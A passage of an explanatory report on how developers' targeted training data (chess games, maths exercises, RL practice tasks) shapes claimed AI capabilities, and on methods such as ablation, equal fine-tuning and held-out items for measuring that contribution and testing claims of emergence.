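# Disclosing the Targeted Training Data Behind Claimed AI Capabilities

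## What targeted training data is and how it enters a model

Targeted training data is data, or a set of practice tasks, that an AI developer adds to a model's training to raise one narrow ability or one test score. The practice is common and usually legitimate, but it can make capability claims harder for outsiders to interpret. A capability claim is a public statement that a model can do something, whether in the form of a test score, a demonstration or a description. Developers make many of these claims in a model card or system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its training, test results and risks. A high arithmetic score suggests broad competence if the model learned arithmetic from general text. The score supports a narrower conclusion if the developer trained the model on several billion words of arithmetic exercises, but the published number looks the same in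 both cases.

### The chess case

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues text a user gives it. Users soon found that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player. Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until that week, only machine-learning models designed for games could play them well. He gave the model the moves so far in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess records, and took its continuation as the next move. The model made no illegal moves in a few thousand, and it still played well in positions that had never occurred online. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, could not finish a game against him without making several illegal moves.

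This looked like emergence in the loose sense, an ability that nobody had trained for. (In the strict sense, emergence is the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack.) Carlini admitted that he had no idea why the model played well. He guessed that it did so because most games people post online are good ones, so predicting the next move comes close to playing a good one. This fits one of his tests, in which he presented positions from chess puzzles as the outcome of absurd but legal sequences of moves, and the model did only about half as well. The moves leading to a position make almost no difference to a conventional chess engine but a great deal to a model that imitates game records. Carlini allowed, however, that the odd sequences might instead have disrupted the model's internal representation of the board.

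*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper published in December, studied whether weak models can supervise stronger ones and used chess puzzles as one of its tasks. An appendix reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher.

Someone at OpenAI deliberately chose a collection of games and set a rating threshold, so the chess in GPT-4's training data was not just stray text from the web. The appendix does not give the number of games, their share of the data or the reason for including them. Burns and colleagues noted that the models in their study share GPT-4's pretraining dataset and that the series leaves out GPT-3.5, so the appendix is not direct evidence about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The match between the two figures of 1800 does not prove much either, since a model can play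 better or worse than the games it imitates.

An amateur experiment largely settled whether game records alone can teach a model to play chess. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen trained a model of 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to predict the next character in PGN records, with no other text and no rules. After training on 5 million games for one day on four consumer graphics cards, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. One model reached 1500 after a few more days of training. The model was not replaying memorised games, since all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Karvonen concluded that the play of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was "not magic" and guessed that its training data held a collection of games like GPT-4's. His guess is reasonable, but the experiment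 shows only that game records suffice for play at the level his models reached. What OpenAI trained its model on remains unknown.

GPT-4 had the games in its training data and still played badly. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, still placed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct first in November 2026 among models that answer without a separate reasoning step, with a rating of 1643. GPT-4 had a rating of 6, far below that of a program that moves at random (400), partly because a second illegal move forfeits the game. Much of the gap seems to come from the chat format. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises tests in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by showing it three examples and making it repeat the whole game before each move. So a developer can add data for an ability and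 then release the model in a format where that ability rarely shows in ordinary use.

*Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum thread where outsiders discuss the same tests, lists four possible explanations: chat training destroys a skill that all large models have, the older model was trained on more chess, the architectures differ, or different kinds of data compete. One commenter estimated, without giving a source, that chess makes up perhaps 1 to 4 per cent of OpenAI's training documents.

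### Where narrow data enters

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. GPT-4 learned from chess games and some mathematics data at this stage. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had mixed in training questions from two tests, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder problems). Each test has separate questions for training and scoring. OpenAI held back some of the training questions, checked that GSM8K's scoring questions were absent, and described the added data as a tiny fraction of the training budget. It advised readers to interpret the GSM8K score as falling between genuine transfer from a few examples and full tuning for the test.

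Near the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller and richer mixture of data. They call this phase mid-training, or annealing when they also reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as a case where even a small fraction of mathematics and code in this phase brought disproportionate gains.

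The OLMo 2 developers documented their targeted training data in unusual detail. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), their early mid-training mixtures contained only web text and left the models struggling on mathematics tests, so they made mathematics a central focus. They iteratively generated new exercises to target common errors on their own validation questions. They also added about 6.5 billion tokens rewritten from a collection of 11 million synthetic questions in the style of GSM8K, and then the GSM8K training set itself. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a model's GSM8K score rose from 35.3 to 83.3 after mid-training on 100 billion tokens of instructions and worked answers, including a large set of mathematics problems. The two scores come from different test formats, so some of the 48-point gain may be due to the change in format.

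After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, 50,000 at a time. When the models were trained only on easy puzzles, they improved on the test set as a whole but not on the hard puzzles.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts instead of example answers. The developer builds an RL environment, a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring, and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, describes a chess model named C1-4B. Its developers fine-tuned a general-purpose model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the move that the engine Stockfish rated best. It found the right first move in 48.1 per cent of puzzles. How much reinforcement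 learning improves a model seems to depend on what the model has already learned in earlier stages. In *Closing the Loop*, a reinforcement learning method added twelve points on GSM8K to a model fresh from pretraining that solved about 30 per cent of the problems. It added nothing on MATH to a mid-trained model that already succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts, although that was a different test and an earlier run.

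### Four origins of an ability

A model's ability can come from leaked test items, incidental data, broad general training or targeted data, and often comes from more than one of these.

Training on leaked test items is widely condemned. It is usually called contamination, or train-test overlap, which is the extent to which a test's items appear in the training data. Overlap can be hard to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) collects research showing that test questions enter training data directly, that searches for matching strings miss paraphrased questions, and that datasets derived from a test can carry its content without repeating its wording. Leaks also happen to developers who look for them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses a contamination incident in four components of the model's question-and-answer data. The standard protection is a held-out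 test, whose items the developer could not have trained on because they are secret or new.

Incidental data is training data that is relevant to a capability but that nobody included for that purpose. For example, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training text of Google's PaLM. In the chess case, Carlini first guessed that the data was incidental.

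Most readers assume that a capability comes from broad general training, which is the hardest origin to establish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training questions to the annealing phase of two models. Meta left both training sets out of the annealing data for the released models. In the experiment, the model with 8 billion parameters gained 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH. The model with 405 billion gained almost nothing, which Meta took as a sign that its flagship reasoned well enough without practice on the specific tests. That may be right, but the largest model may also have already absorbed plenty of similar mathematics, because Meta's annealing recipe gave extra weight to good mathematical and coding text anyway.

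### Four questions that sort cases

Because the origins mix, it helps to ask whether the developer intended the effect of any relevant data, how narrow the data was, how closely it resembled the test, and how much of it the developer used.

Targeted data differs from incidental data in that the developer included it deliberately. This does not imply bad faith. Outsiders can often infer that the choice was deliberate from what the developer did, because nobody filters chess games by player rating or writes millions of exercises in the style of one test by accident. It is harder to tell why the developer made the choice. A developer might add chess games to improve a model's chess, or in the hope that they improve its reasoning generally.

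Tang's own experiment shows how narrow a model trained on targeted data can be. He trained a 25-million-parameter model, KinGPT, on about 13 million puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. On a set of checkmate puzzles it found the right move 81.7 per cent of the time, against 27.9 per cent for ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger trained on games, annotations and chess websites. KinGPT can do nothing except choose chess moves. Tang had also removed every test position from its training data, so a contamination check would have found no problem. A second version, trained on positions from complete engine games, scored 2.2 per cent on the same puzzles. Tang suggests that skill at puzzles may not come easily from game data, but that version was trained on some 240 times fewer positions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the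 quantity. Narrow data can also have wider effects. In *ChessArena* (2025), fine-tuning on chess prepared a model for large later gains on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles.

Training data can be more or less close to a test. The closest data is the test items themselves, followed by paraphrases, synthetic questions that a model writes from the test's examples, and the test's official training questions. Other questions in the same format are less close, and ordinary text on the same subject is less close still. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for the closest kinds of data in the training of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. It compared all 1,535 of its practice tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can rule out copying,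 but practice on the same kind of task would pass it, as it should. Training data can also be close to a test because of how the tester measures ability. The model Karvonen trained on Stockfish games scored 100 to 200 Elo higher than his others, and he pointed out that he had measured them all by playing them against Stockfish.

Developers who give only the share of training data that was targeted reveal little about its quantity. OpenAI's "tiny fraction" was small relative to GPT-4's training budget, while the late phase of the German-English model included roughly 330 billion tokens of mathematics and a trillion of code. The OLMo 2 result suggests that a small fraction can have a considerable effect at the right point in training, so the stage and the number of repetitions matter as well as the total.

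We can partly answer the four questions for GPT-4's chess. OpenAI included the games deliberately but did not say why. The data was narrow, covering a single game in a single notation. It was also very close to the claimed ability to play a full game of chess, since a model plays by continuing a record of the same kind. It was somewhat less close to puzzles. Burns and colleagues observed that the records contain the moves people actually played, while solving a puzzle requires the best move, though they also converted the puzzles into the format of the pretraining games. The amount of data is unknown. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose play caused the surprise, we can't answer any of the four questions.

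### Choosing a mixture by its scores

A harder case is a developer who writes no exercises but tries several mixtures of ordinary data and keeps the one that scores best. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) count this as an implicit form of training on the test task, their term for using knowledge of a test's format or subject in training without using the test items. They name Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as models whose developers chose the pretraining mixture through extensive ablations. In an ablation, the developer retrains the model without a given ingredient, either from the start or from an earlier checkpoint, to see what that ingredient contributed. They regard choosing a mixture this way as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

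In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple argued that every method of selecting data has a target, usually a set of benchmarks that researchers check between attempts, and they built a method that makes the target explicit. It compares a sample of 10 million web documents with example questions from the training parts of chosen tests, ranks the documents by similarity, and trains a simple classifier to extend the ranking to the whole collection. The developer then keeps the top tenth. Models trained on this data needed about half the computing power to match models trained on data from a strong existing selection method. Models aimed at ten standard tests did best on those tests but lost some breadth. When the researchers aimed at 39 different tests instead, the resulting models still equalled or beat those from the existing method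 on the original ten.

The intent behind the Apple method is clear, and the selected documents made up the entire training set. But those documents were ordinary web pages only moderately similar to any test question, and 39 varied tests hardly define a narrow ability. The method is therefore training on the test task but not targeted training data, at least when the developer aims at many tests. It would be both if the developer aimed at a single benchmark, which the researchers note is possible and produces a specialist model.

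The developers of Lucie-7B, a multilingual model, tried ten data configurations for its annealing phase while tracking GSM8K. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the score rose from 6.7 to 23.5 per cent. Because the developers added mathematics data and used a single mathematics score to guide their choices, readers of that score should treat the mathematics data as targeted. *Jais 2* (2026) describes similar trials for an Arabic-centred model, with extra Arabic, English web text and mathematics in the last tenth of training. The gains were largest in the areas that received more data. Arabic is not a narrow ability, especially in a model built for Arabic speakers, but the mathematics data, which the developers judged by GSM8K, is closer to being targeted.

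### When a reader needs to know

Few developers could answer all four questions for every skill, and few readers would want them to. Whether a reader of a capability claim needs the answers depends on what the reader wants to conclude from the claim.

Chess is again a useful example because AI laboratories now compete at it publicly. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the company's chess leaderboard for language models, and presented the gain over the previous generation as a sign of rapid progress. That may be right, but training on chess practice tasks could produce the same rise in rating, and a public ranking gives every developer a reason to add some. The cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants a stronger opponent, but it does matter to someone who infers that the model now plans better in business or in war.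 It also matters to a forecaster who extends a trend from one striking result, such as the score of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and to a regulator who takes a weak score as proof that a dangerous skill is out of reach. These readers need to know what went into the training, and they can learn it only from the developer or from an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access to the developer's internal information similar to that of staff.

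## Measuring how much of a result came from targeted data

The contribution of targeted training data is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have achieved without that data. A version of the model trained without the data usually does not exist, and methods of measurement differ in how closely they approximate it. Ablation is the strongest method, because the developer trains that version. Where nobody can do that, an evaluator can give all the models in a comparison the same task-specific training and see whether the leader stays ahead. The weakest method is to compare a model's score on a public test with its score on secret, newer or altered items, but an outsider can do this with only access to the model.

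### Ablation

Repeating a large model's whole training run without the targeted data roughly doubles the cost of pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ruled out retraining the 56 models in their study as infeasible and too expensive. Developers rarely need to repeat the whole run, because much targeted data is added late in training. A developer who kept a checkpoint from just before the data was added has to repeat only the training that came after it.

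In two early experiments, developers instead added targeted data to measure its effect. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes one using HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Google briefly fine-tuned the models further on web extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set, which had not been part of pretraining. The models' scores rose, and Google concluded that results on the test are sensitive to the contents of the pretraining data. When Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training questions, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved, but the one with 405 billion barely did. A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have greatly overstated the effect on the larger one.

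Results do not carry over reliably between model families either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the same mathematics data for reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

An ablation can also mislead even when it uses the right model. If the developer removes the targeted data without replacing it, the ablated model has had less training as well as different training. If the developer replaces it with general text, the result measures targeted data against general text. Either comparison is reasonable, but readers need to know which one the developer made. Similar material elsewhere in the training data can also hide an effect. Removing the official GSM8K training set from OLMo 2 might barely lower the model's scores, because billions of tokens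 of exercises in the same style would remain. Scores also vary by chance between runs on identical data, and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that a single training run gives no estimate of that variation.

In practice, only the developer, or an embedded assessor who can persuade the developer to pay for the run, can ablate a closed model's training data. Outsiders can do this for open models whose developers publish both the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

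### A worked example

In this example, with invented figures, a developer's previous model scores 40 on a test of spreadsheet work, and its new model scores 82. The new model's training included several thousand practice tasks in the style of the test. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint before those tasks, trains again without them, and gets a model that scores 61.

The jump is 82 − 40 = 42 points. The practice tasks supplied 82 − 61 = 21 of those points, or half. The remaining 21 came from everything else that changed between the previous model and the new one, such as size, general data and training methods.

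The developer then gives both versions of the new model a similar test that no training data targeted, and the version with the practice tasks scores 7 points higher. So a third of the 21-point gain from the practice tasks transferred. A customer who needs help with exactly the tasks in the original test can rely on the score of 82. Someone interested in how much the model has improved at spreadsheets in general should count the practice tasks as worth about 7 points. To find out how well the rest of the jump transfers, the developer would also need the previous model's score on the similar test.

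How much the targeted data contributes depends on the model it is added to. If the developer had added the practice tasks to the previous model, that model might have gained only 10 points, because a weaker model may learn less from the same tasks. When the claim is about the released model, the relevant figure is how much lower that model scores when trained without the data. If the two tests differ in difficulty, 7 points on one could also represent as much progress as 15 on the other.

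Chance affects the transfer figure more than the contribution. If each test has 200 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 points either side of the 21 and about 10 points either side of the 7, so the developer could not rule out that nothing transferred. With 2,000 questions, the margin around the 7 shrinks to about 3 points. (These margins treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows them.)

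### How much transfers from reinforcement learning

Researchers made several such measurements for reinforcement learning (RL) in 2026, using the model before training as the version without the data. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one RL environment at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a grid world. Training in an environment raised the score there by 15 to 79 points. On average, the smaller model gained about 51 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.32 points in the other four, while the larger model gained about 41 and 3.44 points. The average gain in the other environments was therefore only 7 to 8 per cent of the gain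 in the training environment.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Training on search tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score by 18.48 points, apparently because both tasks reward well-chosen queries. Training in the grid world cut the same model's shopping score from 28.59 to 10.25. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on that list. A developer who reported only the grid-world score would have shown a 22-point gain without disclosing the 18-point loss on the shopping task.

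Gandhi and Garg (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, generated 3,255 practice tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. After training on them, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7 to 53.3 per cent on held-out tasks from the same generator. On TerminalBench 2.0, a human-written test, it rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since TerminalBench is much harder and a model near zero has little chance to show what it has learned. Still, the first result alone would give a reader a very different picture of the model. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* treats tasks held out from the training family as a check that training worked, not as evidence of transfer. Readers who see "held-out test" in a model card should therefore ask where the items came from.

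More training does not necessarily improve transfer. In *LegoEnv* (2026), reinforcement learning in 1,516 environments raised a model's outside test score from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent within 40 steps, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The score then stopped improving while the training reward kept rising. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training domain rose.

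The best evidence on the other side comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the comparison is as clean as an ablation. Scores rose on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of the tests came out after the training tasks had been collected, and the pooled improvement on those four was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

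Mehta and colleagues also compared runs of the two models on the same tasks. On one task, the original model built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed all 137. The researchers argue that the model learned habits of finishing work from the training, such as checking every requirement, more than knowledge of any test.

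These results call for caution because the three researchers work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, and ran each test only once. The 20-point gain amounts to four more tasks solved out of 20. All six tests also involve software work, in formats close to those of the training tasks or built on them, whereas the environments that Xi and colleagues used have little in common. That difference and the much larger model may explain why the results diverge. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports similarly broad gains from fine-tuning on 2,852 worked examples, with improvement on all 12 tests, including 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. No single discount for targeted training would fit all these cases, so a developer who claims that a gain transfers needs to measure that transfer for the model in question.

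### Equal fine-tuning

Outsiders who cannot remove targeted data from one model's training can often train all the models being compared on similar data. If one model leads only because it was trained on more of this data, its lead should disappear once the others have been trained on it too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt developed this method in a study they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025.

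They took 56 base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to mention practices such as mixing instructions and answers into pretraining. The two main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted this equation:

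A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the test.
- C is the computing power used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- cₑ is the point of emergence, the level of log C below which models do no better than chance.
- α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log C beyond that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
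- θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power, and is the quantity of interest.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, 25 per cent on a test with four options.
- ε is random noise.

Newer models were ahead of older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. Older models improved greatly, in some cases from random guessing, while newer ones gained comparatively little, so the gap almost disappeared.

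That result by itself could have other explanations, so they tried to create the gap on purpose. They gave some of the older models one round of training on targeted data, compared them with the same models without that training, and found a gap much like the natural one. When they trained both groups on targeted data, the gap disappeared again.

They also changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. These tests normally use the cloze format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they led by more than 11 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the cloze format reduced the newer models' lead to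 less than a point.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
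| Newer and older models | HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. The format experiment is especially persuasive because the questions stayed the same. Memorised answers or wider knowledge should have helped the newer models in both formats, so their advantage on MMLU seems to come mostly from being better at the multiple-choice format.

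Giving every model the same targeted training also changed their ranking. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

Practice also affected emergence in the strict sense. Among the older models, performance on MMLU rose above chance at around 10²² pretraining operations, the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, it did so at around 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computing power explained 63 per cent of the variation before practice and 95 per cent after it, so an ability that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models could now be predicted from small ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues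 cite a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues that found the same shift towards smaller models.

The main findings held up when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024, and when they tested another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. When they divided the models by language instead of date, models trained on both English and Chinese outscored mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Giving both groups equal practice again removed any significant difference.

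The method worked less well on newer tests. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on the hardest MATH problems, equal practice reduced the newer models' lead by only 19 and 33 per cent respectively, and the remaining gaps were still statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the practice data was a poor match for these tests. For example, most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, while those in MMLU Pro have ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation but does not prove it. An evaluator who found a remaining gap in another evaluation could not easily tell whether the leading models were really better or the practice data was unsuitable.

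Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Giving every model comparable task-specific training generally takes a lot of fine-tuning. Theirs took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, an average of roughly 180 hours per model, which is tiny compared with pretraining but substantial for an academic evaluator. For many tasks, suitable training data is expensive or does not exist, and a developer may have trained on private data that nobody else can match. The method also assumes that a model that has already had plenty of task-specific training gains nothing from more, and that such training has much the same effect after pretraining as during it.

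Fine-tuning can also damage a model. Several of the newer models lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, so the researchers had to lower the rate for those models. This could have biased the result against newer models, so in a separate check on MMLU they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older ones as they were. The gap stayed within half a point of zero.

Equal fine-tuning can also close a gap that targeted data did not cause. Suppose a newer model had learned arithmetic from better general text. Fine-tuning an older model on several hundred thousand worked problems might still bring it up to the same level. A closed gap therefore shows that task practice could supply the leader's advantage, but not where the leader got it. The format experiment largely answers this objection for multiple-choice tests, but the study has no equivalent for GSM8K. The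 lack of a significant difference on GSM8K also does not rule out a real one. The estimated effect of everything other than practice is 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so newer models could still have an advantage of several points.

Anyone with the models' weights can run the method. For a closed model, an evaluator can run it only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and can start from the base model only if the developer makes that available too.

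### Secret, newer and altered items

Comparing a model's scores on old and new test questions requires only access to the finished model and a set of new questions. In March 2023 the machine-learning engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones.

Twenty problems are enough because the split is so extreme. If the age of a problem made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old problems would be 1 in 184,756. The recent problems might have been a little harder, but they all came from the easiest group, so difficulty is very unlikely to explain the drop from a perfect score to zero. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4 solved the old problems because its training data contained them or something very close. It is not evidence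 that OpenAI included them deliberately, since Codeforces problems and their solutions are widely available on the web. The result also counts against the idea that GPT-4 had learned to solve such problems through practice, because that skill should have carried over to at least some of the new ones.

Most gaps are much smaller, and a difference in difficulty could plausibly explain them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building a matched control, a set of unpublished tasks with the same difficulty characteristics as the public test. The evaluator runs each model on both under the same conditions and subtracts the control score from the public score. Matching is hard to get right. The same work describes researchers who built a matched version of a public question-answering test and required it to pass four statistical similarity checks. Among 20 models, some still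 scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. That may reflect exposure to the public questions, but a difference in difficulty that the checks missed could account for part of it.

Comparing the gap between public and private scores across models can help distinguish contamination from an easier public set, which should favour every model by a similar amount. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. One model scored 9.6 points higher on the public tasks, the largest gap, while another scored 0.8 points lower on them. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason for further checking, not as evidence of contamination, because it compared few models, with more from some companies than others.

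Evaluators can also alter existing items, which takes less work than writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment by Lo and Lo on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE test. Lo and Lo had changed the requirements or the starting code and updated the automatic checks to match. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. These drops suggest that both models relied partly on familiarity with the original tasks. But an alteration can also make a task harder, so the drops of 13 and 16 points don't isolate the effect of familiarity.

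The same researchers also estimated the effect of leaked test questions by marking wrong every question that a base model could write out without having seen it in the prompt. The average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among four models. The correction is deliberately harsh. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the score fell from 100 to 3.66, though the model could surely have solved many of the leaked problems without the leak. The detected leaks therefore contributed at most 16.6 points to the average, but leaks that the strict matching rule missed could have added more.

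All of these comparisons detect whether a score depends on particular test questions, but targeted practice can raise a score without that dependence. A model that has practised thousands of problems in the style of a test should do better on its old, new and secret questions alike, so there may be no gap between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with restricted access, and MuSR, a reasoning test that was then very new. The organisers of a public leaderboard had chosen both partly because contamination was unlikely. At equal computing power, newer models outscored older ones on both tests, but the lead disappeared after equal fine-tuning. To detect this kind of practice, an outsider has to change the format or the kind of task as well as the questions.

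## Checking a claim that an ability emerged without training for it

When developers or journalists say that an ability emerged, they often don't mean that the model acquired it without anyone's help, though people tend to conclude that. The review *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) found that researchers use the term both for sudden jumps in test scores and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. In practice, it conflates three claims: that the ability appeared suddenly as models grew, that nobody intended it, and that nothing in the training data taught it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

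### Sudden, unintended and untaught

To support a claim that an ability appears suddenly, researchers need scores from models of several sizes, trained in the same way on the same data. The sizes must be close enough that an apparent jump isn't just a gap between measurements. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, argued that the models in published series are rarely this close in size. They wrote that we would probably see a smooth transition if developers also trained models between the common sizes of 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters.

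A claim that an ability is unintended is a claim about the developer, so the evidence is in the developer's records of what data it added or favoured, what practice tasks it built and which tests it monitored while making those choices. An outsider can sometimes refute the claim but can't confirm it. For example, the rating threshold for the chess games in GPT-4's training data refutes it for chess. Even a true claim may mean little. Rogers and Luccioni remarked that if an ability counts as emergent whenever the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web.

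To show that an ability is untaught, researchers have to search the training data for anything that could have taught it, and preferably remove what they find and train the model again. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no ability that had passed such a test, and said researchers lacked even a method for relating the text in the training data to a particular output. Testing a model on new questions is not enough, because the questions may closely resemble something in the training data, some of which may never have been public. For example, OpenAI could have trained on the difficult test cases that researchers had submitted to GPT-3.

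Whether an ability emerged without training for it depends on how closely data must relate to the ability to count as teaching it. Everything a language model does depends on its training data in some way, so under a broad enough definition, every ability was taught. The claim becomes testable when the developer names the kind of data that was supposedly absent, such as translated sentences for a claim about translation.

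### The argument over sudden jumps

In the strict sense, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than chance with about 10 billion parameters, but clearly better with 70 to 280 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more, including dangerous ones.

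Wei and colleagues also saw that the scoring method could explain some of the jumps. A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, larger models predicted the correct answer better even where their scores stayed flat. Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the centre of their argument. Suppose that a correct answer consists of L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then approximately

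accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose an answer has five digits, with one token per digit, and p is the chance of getting each digit right. If p rises steadily with model size from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.2 per cent to 8 per cent to 59 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger models. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5.

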